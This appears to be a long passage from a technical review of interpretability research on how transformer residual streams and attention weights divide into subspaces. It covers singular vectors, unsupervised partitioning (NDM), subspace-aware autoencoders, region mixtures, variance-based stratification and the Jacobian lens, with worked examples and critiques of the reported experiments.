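One direction in head 11.7 writes towards words such as "her" and "herself", but its average strength was nearly the same in masculine prompts (0.755) as in feminine ones (0.774). Its strength therefore gives almost no information about which pronoun is correct, and the trained weights nearly removed it. It looks like the main source of feminine pronouns if one examines only the head's weights, because its singular value is 22, more than twice that of the other directions Ahmad and colleagues list for this task.

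Singular vectors also may not match the features a model uses, because they are perpendicular by construction and features in superposition are not. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a small artificial model with known features. They trained its attention head to attend when one token had a particular feature and the other token had a matching one. The head's singular vectors lined up with these features, and the features the head needed became perpendicular to the others. For a single pair of matching features, they proved that the alignment is exact if the features spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, correlations between features distort it.

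In real models the true features are unknown, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of this account. If singular vectors match features, a few pieces of the QK matrix should explain why a head prefers one token to the others. For heads used in the indirect-object task in Pythia-160M, one to four pieces were typically enough. The effect disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same. The pieces that contributed most often had some of the smallest singular values. This evidence is indirect, because a few pieces can account for the attention score without each one matching a meaningful feature.

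Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, include use in the measure itself. They train a decomposition of the weights together with a set of activation features, which determine when each piece is active. The connection from piece a to a later piece b is

connection = (average output of a, counted only when b is active) × (u_a · v_b)

In the example with heads A and B, the weaker piece of A writes in exactly the direction that B reads, so u_a · v_b is 1. If A wrote one unit along this direction in only 2% of cases, and B's piece was active in all of those cases, the connection score would be 0.02. With this score, Cao and colleagues recovered several known parts of the indirect-object circuit without labels for the heads. They also applied the decomposition to a matrix in the model Qwen-3-8B.

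### Why channels are not blocks

Each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small writes to a 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. These add up to 9,216 dimensions in a stream of 768, so the subspaces can't all be separate. The 12 heads of a single layer could exactly fill the stream with separate subspaces, since 12 × 64 is 768, but trained models don't seem to divide the space this way. *Flag Varieties* (2026) reports that the query subspaces of heads in the same layer overlap markedly more than random subspaces do in pretrained transformers. It suggests that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may favour redundant heads.

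The boundaries between heads may not be the right places to divide attention weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into one-dimensional pieces that need not be perpendicular. They trained the pieces so that only a few were necessary for any input, even when an adversary chose which of the others to remove. In the attention layers, most pieces spanned several heads.

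A channel is therefore a weaker structure than a block. It connects particular heads, but other heads can write to the same direction. Finding a hundred channels would not provide a direct sum, because they may overlap and leave much of the stream unassigned. Dividing the whole stream into blocks would also require the weights between blocks to be close to zero, whereas a channel only requires one strong connection.

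### What weights add to activations

Weights show which connections are possible on every input, so a channel found in them can't be an artefact of a few test prompts. Rotating the stream and the weights together leaves the singular values and angles unchanged. The analysis can also suggest functions to look for. Yamagiwa and colleagues noticed that head 4.7 in GPT-2 small overlaps with many earlier and later heads, then saw from its attention patterns that it mostly attends to its own token.

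Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) provide some theoretical support for reading connections this way in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They study attention-only transformers that learn to continue patterns in their prompts. They define a family of weights in which later heads' QK matrices are built from earlier heads' OV matrices, and prove that training that starts in this family stays in it. They have only experimental evidence that training from other starting points approaches the family.

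Analysing the weights alone still misses much of what happens when the model runs. Because of the normalisation step, writing a large vector in one direction weakens what later heads read from every other direction, even perpendicular ones. Feed-forward layers between two heads can also cancel or change a signal passing from one to the other.

Attention also depends on context. An OV channel carries information only if the head attends to the right token, and overlap between subspaces doesn't show which token that will be. Rotary position embeddings, which many current models use, make attention harder to read from the weights because they rotate queries and keys according to their positions. The query and key subspaces stay fixed, but how their directions pair up depends on the distance between tokens, so there is no single QK matrix to decompose. Merullo and colleagues could not calculate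 their query and key scores for such models.

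## Partitioning the whole space without labels

Probes and DAS are used to find one property at a time, and the channels between attention heads leave much of the residual stream unassigned. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) divides the whole stream at once. Its method, neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), takes a large sample of activations and returns perpendicular blocks that together make up the full space. It needs no labels and no hypothesis about the model's algorithm.

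### Features that exclude each other

The method is based on the idea that mutually exclusive features can share dimensions in superposition with little error. In the pentagon from the first section, two neighbouring features distort each other's readings when both are active. If only one of the five is active at a time, its reading is 1 and the other readings are at most 0.31, so a threshold can remove them.

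Mutually exclusive features are common in text. The previous token can't be both "the" and "a", and the subject of a sentence can't be both Alice and Bob. Any variable that takes one value at a time produces a group of such features, one for each value. Features from different groups do occur together, so keeping the groups perpendicular would prevent interference between them. If the stream works this way, each group has its own block, with superposition inside the blocks but not between them.

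Huang and Hahn checked this in a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstructs them. The features formed two groups of 20. On each input, a group had a 25% chance of having no active feature. Otherwise exactly one of its features was active, with a random strength between 0 and 1. The trained network stored the two groups in perpendicular subspaces of five dimensions each, and its reconstructions left only 5.9% of the variance unexplained.

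The separation weakened under other conditions. When each group was inactive 75% of the time, features from different groups were active together less often, and the groups overlapped slightly. In another test, four groups had to fit into 10 dimensions, and the network superposed the two groups whose individual features were rarest. Real models are also short of dimensions, so they may not keep every group separate.

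### Finding the blocks

Like DAS, NDM trains a rotation R and then cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. For each activation and each block, it finds the nearest neighbour, which is the other activation whose part in that block is closest. Training adjusts R to make these distances small:

loss = (1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖x_n(s) − x_n*(s)‖

Here N is the number of activations, x_n(s) is the part of activation n in block s, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block.

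Suppose there are four activations, (1,0,1), (1,0,2), (0,1,1) and (0,1,2). The first two coordinates hold two mutually exclusive features, and the third holds an independent quantity. If the first two coordinates form one block and the third forms another, then in each block every activation has the same part as another activation, and the loss is 0. If instead the first and third coordinates form one block and the second forms another, the parts in the larger block are (1,1), (1,2), (0,1) and (0,2). Each is a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the loss is 1. The loss is higher because the larger block now combines two independent quantities, which spreads the points out.

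Another argument for the objective doesn't require exclusive features. It uses the total correlation, which measures how strongly the blocks depend on each other:

total correlation = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(whole vector)

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In the example, each of the two blocks in the right division has two equally likely values, so its entropy is 1 bit. The whole vector has four equally likely values, or 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The wrong division gives 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 bit, because the first coordinate determines the second.

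Rotating the space doesn't change the entropy of the whole vector, so any rotation that lowers the entropies of the blocks also lowers the total correlation. A standard estimate of entropy uses the logarithms of nearest-neighbour distances, so shrinking these distances should make the blocks more independent. The link is only approximate because NDM minimises the distances themselves, but taking logarithms brought no improvement in early trials.

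Gradient-based training can't choose the number of blocks or their sizes, so NDM finds them by merging:

1. Start with small blocks of equal size and train R.
2. At intervals, estimate the mutual information between every two blocks, which is how much the contents of one reveal about the other. Divide it by the number of dimensions the two blocks have in total.
3. Merge the pairs with the highest values above a threshold, and continue training.
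4. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

On the network with 40 features, NDM started with six two-dimensional blocks and ended with two six-dimensional blocks, each holding one group. In a network with four groups, blocks that belonged together had scores of 0.55 and 0.49 in step 2, and all other pairs scored below 0.03. With 160 features in 32 dimensions, or 400 in 64, NDM came close to the true division but did not match it exactly, because training sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one block.

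### Five variables in GPT-2 small

To test NDM on a language model, Huang and Hahn used two tasks whose circuits other researchers had already mapped in GPT-2 small. One is the indirect-object task from the previous section. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model gathers the information it needs in stages:

- By layer 4, the token after each name carries a record of that name.
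- By layer 6, the second "John" carries the position of the first one, meaning whether it came before or after "Mary".
- By layer 8, the last token carries both the repeated name and its position, which the mover heads then use.

This gives four variables to look for, since layer 8 has two. The greater-than task adds a fifth, the last two digits of the starting year, which the last token carries by layer 9.

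For each variable, the researchers built donor prompts that change it. For example, swapping the names in the opening clause changes their positions, and replacing 1732 with 1701 changes the digits of the year. They patched one block at a time and measured how much the model's preference for correct answers fell. If a variable has its own block, patching that block should produce nearly all of the effect.

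They summarised the results with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With S blocks and an effect Δ for each, it is

G = Σ_i Σ_j |Δ_i − Δ_j| / (2S Σ_i Δ_i)

The coefficient is 0 if all blocks have the same effect and close to 1 if one block has the entire effect. For four blocks with effects of 9, 1, 1 and 1, it is 48/96, or 0.5. For the starting year in GPT-2, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of valid answers by 29.7 percentage points, while patching the next most important block lowered it by 5.4. The coefficient was 0.72. After looking at several such cases, the researchers decided that a good division should score above 0.6.

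A very large block would score well just by containing everything, and so would a block that captures most of the variance. The researchers therefore also calculated two adjusted scores, dividing each effect by the block's dimension in one and by the block's variance in the other. The table shows the unadjusted scores for each variable and the average over all three versions.

| Method | Previous name | Position, layer 6 | Position, layer 8 | Repeated name | Starting year | Average, all versions |
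|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Clustered autoencoder features | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Principal components | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.21 |

The row for principal components shows the better of two ways of assigning them to blocks. For the clustered features, each block is a group of similar directions from a sparse autoencoder. These blocks did better than NDM on both variables at layer 8. Averaged over the five variables, the unadjusted scores are almost equal, at 0.69 for NDM and 0.68 for clustered features.

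NDM's lead therefore comes from the adjusted scores. The gap is widest when scores are divided by dimension, with NDM averaging 0.71 and clustered features 0.42. Clustered features concentrate the effects about as well, but in larger blocks, which are more likely to hold other information.

The 0.71 score is probably too high, because Huang and Hahn used the same five tests to choose NDM's settings. Across the 24 combinations of settings they tried, the average score ranged from 0.52 to 0.71, with a median of 0.63. They chose the settings for clustered features in the same way, and 22 of the 24 NDM combinations scored higher than the best clustered-feature result, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact score. The choice of text also mattered, as the same settings gave 0.61 with activations from OpenWebText, a collection similar to GPT-2's training data.

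The test has a further limitation, in that it measures only the size of each effect. Interchange-intervention accuracy would also show whether the patched model gives the answer that the donor predicts. (Patches can also act through pathways the model doesn't normally use, though the researchers argue that this is less likely when blocks are nearly independent.)

### When memory and prompt disagree

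No one had mapped comparable circuits in the larger models Huang and Hahn wanted to test, so they used prompts in which two sources of information conflict. A prompt might state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later ask for his field again. The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the prompt about 60% of the time.

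One kind of donor prompt replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name, so the model has nothing to recall, but the false statement still applies. The other replaces only the first mention, so the model can still recall what it knows about Planck, but the false statement is no longer about him.

NDM divided Qwen's 1,536-dimensional stream at layer 11. When the researchers patched one 256-dimensional block from the first kind of donor, the model always copied the prompt. Patching the same block from the second kind left the model's answers unchanged, so the block seems to matter for recall but not for copying. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern. Gemma-2-2B also had blocks that mattered much more for one source than for the other. When the researchers instead divided the stream using random rotations, principal components or the model's original coordinates, blocks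 that affected one source usually affected both.

In Qwen, many blocks of the original coordinates were already nearly independent, so the result for these coordinates suggests that statistical independence alone does not separate the model's two ways of answering.

These experiments used 552 Nobel laureates for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, and the researchers again tried several settings and kept the best. They claim that the blocks play a role in recall or copying, but not that they store the knowledge itself. A block might hold information that supports the process, such as the fact that a name has occurred before.

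### What the blocks hold

To find out what each block in GPT-2 small encodes, Huang and Hahn collected about 1.2 million activations at each of the four layers. For a chosen token and block, they looked for other activations whose components in that block pointed in nearly the same direction. The block likely encodes whatever the inputs that produced those activations have in common.

One example was the word "a" in a text about software licences. One block retrieved other instances of "a", and another retrieved words that also follow "under". A third retrieved words at about the same position, near the 118th token, and a fourth retrieved texts about licences and permissions. Each block held the same kind of information when the researchers tried other words.

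At layer 4, NDM found 11 blocks. One holds the previous token. In the patching test for that variable, patching this block changed the output by 3.60, while patching any other block changed it by at most 0.03. Other blocks hold the position, the topic and whether the current word has appeared before.

The rest of the stream is less clearly divided. Five blocks, which together span 512 of the 768 dimensions, all encode the last few tokens in slightly different ways. The researchers could not interpret two other blocks.

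Some blocks also change roles. The repetition block marks a word as repeated only if the word is fairly uncommon and has occurred before, and otherwise encodes the current word. The researchers suggest that encoding the current word could be a default state that the model overwrites when it detects a repetition, or that NDM may have mixed two blocks.

A block can also be important even when it is hard to interpret. At layer 8, one 32-dimensional block had the largest effect in the test for the position of the repeated name, but nearly all of its activations point the same way, so searching for activations with similar directions reveals little.

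NDM makes several assumptions. In GPT-2 it started from blocks of 32 dimensions and could only merge them, so a variable with few values, such as sentiment, can't have a small block of its own. The blocks also have to be perpendicular to each other. Variables that are strongly related in the data, such as a city's country and continent, tend to end up in the same block even if the model uses them separately. DAS can look for a separate block for each because it relies on the effects of patches instead of statistical independence.

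### Learning directions first

The clustered features in the GPT-2 test represent an older approach, which learns a large dictionary of directions and then looks for subspaces among them. A sparse autoencoder computes a strength a_j for each of its m directions d_j and approximates the activation as

h ≈ a_1 d_1 + … + a_m d_m

Only a few strengths are non-zero for any given activation. Some autoencoders enforce this by keeping only the k largest strengths. Others add to the reconstruction error a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths' absolute values.

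Each direction is supposed to represent one feature, but some features need several dimensions. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) analyse this mismatch in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle of radius 1, like the circle of months, and the autoencoder can use only one direction at a time. A direction that is off by an angle θ leaves an error of sin θ. Keeping every error below 0.1 limits each direction to about 5.7° on either side, so covering the circle takes 16 directions, even if negative strengths let each direction cover the opposite arc too. Keeping every error below 0.01 takes 158.

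In general, take a feature with m dimensions and size t, an allowed error of ε and at most k directions at a time, with k smaller than m. The number of directions then grows at least as fast as

(t/ε)^((m − k)/k)

If k is at least m, m directions are enough to reconstruct the feature exactly, but having more still lowers the usual penalty on the sum of the strengths. To represent the point (0.71, 0.71) with the two coordinate axes, the strengths must add up to 1.42, whereas a dictionary that also has a diagonal direction needs a strength of only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such directions lowers the penalised loss even though the original ones already span the plane. Their proof doesn't cover autoencoders that keep the k largest strengths.

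A single feature can therefore be split across many directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) proposes a way to reassemble such features. The method is to group dictionary directions by the angles between them, reconstruct activations from one group at a time, and use principal components to look for structure in the reconstructions.

Huang and Hahn adapted this method to produce the complete division in their GPT-2 test. They took the groups one by one and removed from each the directions assigned to earlier groups. Changing the order changed the average score by up to 0.11, so the groups evidently shared directions, and making them perpendicular required a partly arbitrary choice about where to assign the shared ones.

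### Learning small subspaces directly

Dalili and Mahdavi avoid the problem by making the subspace the basic unit of the autoencoder. Their subspace-aware sparse autoencoder (SASA) divides the dictionary into groups of r directions, and each group produces r numbers instead of one. SASA keeps the s groups whose numbers are largest overall and sets the rest to zero. It doesn't penalize individual directions inside a group, so an active group can use all of them. A separate penalty encourages groups to use fewer dimensions when fewer are enough.

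The SASA trained for GPT-2 small has 4,096 groups of six directions, with 20 groups active for each token. It was compared with three ordinary autoencoders that had the same number of directions and active values, on ten families of concepts such as weekdays and countries. A linear classifier using a single SASA group could tell which member of a family was present 86.2% of the time. A classifier using up to six directions from the best ordinary autoencoder reached 68.9%.

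SASA reconstructed activations slightly less well than ordinary autoencoders did. It scored 98.7% and they scored 99.6% to 99.7%, where 100% means that the model predicts text as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations. SASA's groups were also harder to describe. Written explanations predicted when a group would be active with a score of 83.2%, compared with 86.3% to 88.4% for ordinary directions.

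To test whether a model uses these subspaces, Dalili and Mahdavi chose one group for months and one for weekdays at layer 8 of Mistral-7B. They removed the activation's component in the group's subspace on prompts where a month or weekday should come next. On other prompts, they added a vector from the subspace to promote the concept. The table shows the total probability of all month names or all weekday names.

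| Intervention | Months | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|
| No change, concept expected | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Remove the chosen subspace | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Remove a random subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| No change, concept not expected | 5.6% | 5.0% |
| Add the vector at normal strength | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| Add the vector at double strength | 78.7% | 80.1% |

Adding random vectors of the same size never raised the probability above 6%. The model therefore uses these subspaces, but removing them still leaves the probability of a month name at 40.9%, so other parts of the stream must also carry the information. Because the test combines all twelve months, it shows that the group influences whether the model names a month, but not whether it determines which one.

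The SASA groups for GPT-2 can't form one direct sum because together they have 24,576 dimensions, 32 times as many as the stream. The 20 groups active for one token have at most 120 dimensions, which would fit in the 768-dimensional stream without overlapping. Perhaps only the subspaces in use at the same time need to be independent. The stream would then have a different direct sum for each set of active features, and no single list of blocks would cover all inputs.

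This could still be compatible with the larger blocks that NDM finds, if each small subspace lies inside one of them. The groups for different months or topics would then share a block, as the exclusive features do in the toy network. Measuring how much of each SASA group falls within each NDM block would test this.

### The same idea in image models

In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) developed a nearly identical method for vision models. Their block-sparse featurizers also keep the blocks with the largest activity and let the values within a block vary freely. On artificial data built from known lines and curved shapes, a single block recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of the matching shape, compared with about 53% for a single direction from an ordinary autoencoder.

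Fel and colleagues also used these models to estimate how many dimensions a typical feature needs. Larger blocks always reconstruct activations better, so the researchers compared the number of bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Some of these bits record which units are active. If each block has three directions, identifying 2 active blocks out of 8 takes about 4.8 bits, while identifying 6 separate directions out of 24 takes about 17. Larger blocks also have more values to record, which limits their useful size. For the image model DINOv3, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions. Blocks that were allowed 16 dimensions still used only about three on average.

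The causal evidence comes from SDXL, an image generator. Fel and colleagues found a block that was active for pretzels, prompted the model for a pretzel, and set the block's contents to different values during generation. The pictures varied smoothly as the values changed. This experiment has no numerical score, and it doesn't show what happens to features held in other blocks.

Blocks of this kind can also split a feature between them. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, trained ten copies of a block-sparse featurizer on the same artificial data from different random starting points. Many curved features occupied one block in some copies and two nearly perpendicular blocks in others, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Each feature had its own block in at least one copy, so the splits came from training and not from the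 features themselves.

Jerpelea and Ananthram found the same problem in two real image models, where they had to remove quite a few blocks at once to see a clear effect on a set of features. In the artificial data, they reduced the problem by making overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of curved features recovered well from 77% to 90%. Their results suggest that complete partitions such as NDM's could also split a single feature between two perpendicular blocks.

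Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity is a poor match for language, where features may be organised in hierarchies or develop over time. SASA's results suggest that it works for some families of words, such as weekdays and months, but these are unusually well suited to it.

### Regions instead of blocks

All the methods so far describe an activation as a sum of parts. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, start from where the activation lies. They use a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that divides the space into regions and gives each region its own centre and a small set of directions. An activation in region k is approximately

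x ≈ μ_k + W_k z

where μ_k is the centre, the columns of W_k are the local directions, and z gives the position along each of them. The model also estimates how likely it is that the activation belongs to each region, and training fits the centres and directions together.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, each region with ten local directions. Some regions cover a broad theme, such as film genres, with local directions that separate fantasy from detective stories. Others are narrow, such as one that contains uses of the word "National" and has directions that separate sports leagues from government committees. Related regions often lie close together. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% had at least one region with the same theme among their three nearest neighbours.

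The main causal test used the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, on which DAS did best. Three of its variables are a city's continent, language and country. The fourth is a pointer to the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. A trained mask selected the centres and local directions to patch, so this step did use labels. The table shows the accuracy for Gemma-2-2B.

| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Region centres only | DAS |
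|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 86% | 84.2% |
| Language | 58.9% | 64.0% | 64% | 69.7% |
| Country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 59% | 67.7% |
| Answer position | 64.9% | 80.2% | 39% | 92.0% |

The regions did better than the autoencoder on every variable, in Llama too. Part of this lead may come from training the mixtures on the benchmark's own prompts. DAS was ahead on every variable except the continent in both models, with its largest lead, 21 percentage points, on the answer position in Llama.

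The centres alone were enough for the facts about cities, so moving an activation from one region to another changes these facts. Patching the answer position also required the local directions, and accuracy fell from 80% to 39% without them.

Shafran and colleagues also steered the models' writing by moving activations part of the way towards a region's centre. A language model scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. On Gemma, the median score was about twice that of steering with autoencoder directions. On Llama it was about a third higher, although the method did poorly at one of the two layers. Prompting worked better than both methods. Steering towards a centre moves the whole activation, so it can also change information unrelated to the concept.

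A single set of blocks may not suit every input if the directions that matter differ from region to region, but these results don't rule one out. DAS uses the same subspace for every input and still does better on most of the variables. The local directions of different regions could also lie in different parts of one global partition.

A mixture of regions is poorly suited to activations that contain several independent features. Suppose one feature moves the activation to (1,0) and another moves it to (0,1). If both are present, the activation is (1,1). A mixture with centres at (1,0) and (0,1) combines them with weights that add up to 1, so it can reach only points on the line between them, such as (0.5,0.5). A third region could represent the combination, but giving every combination its own region quickly becomes impractical. With 1,000 possible words and 100 possible topics, a mixture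 would need 100,000 regions, while a sum needs only 1,100 vectors.

Fel and colleagues found this problem in their artificial data, where each activation is a sum of several shapes. The mixture recovered only 38% of the variance of each shape. Keeping the learned subspaces but adding their contributions instead of averaging them raised recovery to 88%.

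## Ordering the stream by variance and by effect on the output

A researcher can rank directions by a measured quantity and cut the ranking at chosen points, instead of looking for blocks with natural boundaries. The resulting parts have an order, but the directions' roles in the model may not change at the cuts, so whether they do has to be tested separately.

### Variance after removing the predicted token

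Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, describes the four-part division mentioned in the first section. It starts from the direction of the predicted token, which is that token's row in the unembedding matrix. At each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run a set of prompts and take the stream vector at the last token of each.
2. Remove each vector's component along the direction of the token that the model will predict for that prompt. This component is P.
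3. Apply principal component analysis to the remainders from all the prompts. The top few directions span D.
4. Remove D and repeat the analysis. The new top directions span S.
5. Call whatever is left F.

The number of directions in D and S depends on the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions share the variance:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction. Three directions with equal variance give a ratio of 3, while variances of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. Guda limits D to between 2 and 12 directions and S to between 4 and 16, so F has about 99% or more of the stream's dimensions.

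Guda describes D as closer to the prediction than S, and S as closer than F. "Closer" refers to their order by variance, as Guda explains in a later summary, not to an angle, since all three are supposed to be perpendicular to P. (The formulas guarantee that D is perpendicular to P only if every prompt leads to the same predicted token, because all the prompts share D but each has its own P.) The method is therefore close to ordinary principal component analysis with one direction removed first.

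### Eighteen models and an angle of 84° to 87°

Guda applied the method to 18 models from six families, with 7 to 120 billion parameters. Ten were instruction-tuned and eight were base models. Guda used three sets of prompts: 224 short questions with one-word answers, 96 story openings, and 84 varied prompts that included code, mathematics and several languages.

In the instruction-tuned models, the direction of the predicted token was 84° to 87° from the main directions of variance, averaged over layers. A random direction would give a similar angle. In 4,096 dimensions, it would typically be about 89° from any single axis and about 85° from the subspace spanned by the top 30. The average angle therefore does little to support Guda's suggestion that models keep most of their variation away from the predicted token's direction so that it does not disturb the prediction. The angle is more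 informative at the final layer, where the predicted token's direction was somewhat closer to the main directions of variance, at 73° for the short questions and just over 80° for the other prompts.

D had a participation ratio of about 4 on the short questions, and S about 10.5. Neither ratio grew with the width of the stream, which ranged from 2,880 to 8,192. Guda concludes that wider models produce their predictions through an equally narrow part of the stream. But the participation ratio of F did not grow with width either.

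The ratio for D also depended on the prompts, averaging 13.6 on the story openings. In further experiments, Guda found that paraphrasing the questions or adding clutter barely changed the ratio, but including more questions with different content raised it substantially. The ratio therefore reflects how varied the prompts' content is and does not give the size of a fixed part of the model.

### Scrambling one part at a time

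To test what the parts do, Guda scrambled them one at a time in the ten instruction-tuned models by applying a random rotation to the coordinates inside each part. The rotation changes the part's direction but not its length. For example, a 90° rotation turns the coordinates (3,1) into (−1,3).

A single scramble at an early layer turned D by about 102°, but in the seven models that are not mixtures of experts, later layers reduced the difference to less than 2° by the second-to-last layer. (A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its feed-forward weights.) Guda therefore applied the same rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the layers. The models continued 80 story openings for 64 tokens each, and Guda compared the results with the unmodified continuations.

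The table shows the average position of the first token that changed, counting the first generated token as 0. The figure for the random subspace comes from Guda's summary. The other columns sort the continuations by how they changed.

| Part scrambled | Dimensions | First changed token | Nearly the same | Same kind of text, new content | Different kind of text | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
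| D | 12 | 1.17 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 5.63 | 10.1% | 77.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Top of F | 33–51 | 6.52 | 12.2% | 72.3% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random subspace | 12 | 22.86 | 67.2% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

The top of F comes next in the same order and consists of the directions with the most variance after D and S are removed.

Scrambling D changed the first token in 64% of cases and often changed the kind of response. In one example from another prompt set, Llama 8B was prompted to continue an unfinished sentence about consciousness. With D scrambled, it generated a comment that the question was incomplete. When S was scrambled instead, its first 25 tokens were the same as without scrambling, and it then went on to discuss the philosopher David Chalmers.

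The averages for D and S came in the same order in all ten models, but some models differed in other ways. In GPT-OSS 120B, scrambling S changed the first token more often than scrambling D (36.2% against 28.8%). In Mixtral, scrambling the top of F produced a different kind of text in 15% of cases, about the same as scrambling S and well above the 6% average for the top of F across all prompts. In Gemma 27B and both GPT-OSS models, scrambling D did not produce the high rate of changed framing.

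### A continuum across the cut between S and F

Scrambling the directions just beyond the cut between S and F had a similar effect to scrambling S, in both the timing and the kind of change. The timing differed by 0.89 tokens on average (95% confidence interval −1.41 to 3.18), compared with 4.46 tokens between D and S. The effects should have differed if S and F were separate units. Guda takes their similarity as a sign that the cuts divide a continuum.

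The evidence suggests a continuum but is limited. With only ten models, a difference of up to about three tokens remains possible. The top of F also has two to three times as many dimensions as S, so a weaker effect per dimension could have produced a similar total.

Another measurement seems to show a sharp change at the cut. In D, prompts from the same group (such as rewordings of one question) point in more similar directions than prompts from different groups. In F, the reverse was true for 27 of 30 combinations of model and prompt set. Guda suggests that F compensates for differences between prompts that lead to similar outputs.

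The method could also produce this reversal by itself. Suppose one group has the points (4,1) and (4,−1), and another has (−4,1) and (−4,−1). Removing the first coordinate, which has the most variance, leaves 1 and −1 in each group. The two members of a group now point in opposite directions, while pairs from different groups point the same way half the time. The effect should be strongest in small groups, which matches the data. For the top of F, its average size was 0.15 with groups of 16, 0.25 with groups of 8 and 0.44 with groups of 4. Guda attributes the trend to the variety of the prompts, which increased as the groups got smaller. Comparing groups of different sizes within one prompt set would help separate the two explanations.

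### Weak controls and a large effect from F

Guda says the random subspace is not a neutral control, because it sometimes overlaps with directions that matter. Using it also makes a much smaller change, since a random 12-dimensional subspace holds on average less than 0.5% of the vector's squared length, even in the narrowest of these models, whereas the top of F holds 23% to 31% of F's squared length. A fairer comparison would match the size of the change as well as the number of dimensions.

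Guda also acknowledges that no experiment replaced the predicted token's direction with another token's direction or a random one. Without that comparison, the results can't show that the predicted token matters for the ordering. The stream has thousands of directions, and removing one that is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance might leave D and S almost unchanged.

Scrambling the directions along which F changed most from token to token had the largest effect. Guda found these directions by tracking F as the models generated text, then scrambled 64 dimensions in nine models and 10 in Mistral 7B. The text became incoherent in 92.3% of cases, compared with 4% to 9% for D, S and the top of F. In another test, Guda replaced F at each step with its value from the previous token, and every continuation changed by the second generated token.

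F is almost the whole stream, so it is unsurprising that the model needs an up-to-date F. Scrambling 64 dimensions is more informative, but the 12-dimensional control is too small for a fair comparison, and some of the damage may come from activations the model never normally produces. The result still shows that low variance across prompts is a poor guide to importance. Directions that differ little between the ends of different prompts can change a lot from one token to the next.

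### The Jacobian lens

Variance measures how much activations move along a direction, but not how that movement affects the model's output. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) instead looks for directions by their effect on the output. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and most of their experiments use Claude Sonnet 4.5.

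Their method, the Jacobian lens, builds on the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix directly to the stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens score highest. The logit lens works only if directions mean the same thing at that layer as at the end. The Jacobian lens estimates how directions change in between:

1. Choose a layer ℓ and a token position t. Calculate how a very small change to the stream there would affect the final-layer stream at t and at every later position t′. The matrix of these effects is called a Jacobian.
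2. Average these matrices over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is one matrix for the layer:

   J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

3. Multiply the unembedding matrix W_U by J_ℓ. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the lens vector for one token. It is the direction at layer ℓ that, on average, most raises the token's score now or later in the text.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the row of W_U for "ant" is (1,0). If the second coordinate at layer ℓ typically doubles and becomes the first coordinate by the end, the lens vector for "ant" is (0,2). The logit lens would measure "ant" along the first coordinate and miss it.

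To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ, apply the usual normalisation and unembedding, and list the tokens with the highest scores. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list at intermediate layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly show the next token. In the layers between, they often contain concepts that the model is using but not outputting.

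The lens predicts the next token less well than the logit lens at most layers. But removing a lens vector for an intermediate concept, such as the spider, changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens direction.

### J-space is not a linear subspace

The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the lens vectors overlap and together may span the whole stream rather than a smaller block. Gurnee and colleagues define J-space as the set of vectors that combine only a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights.

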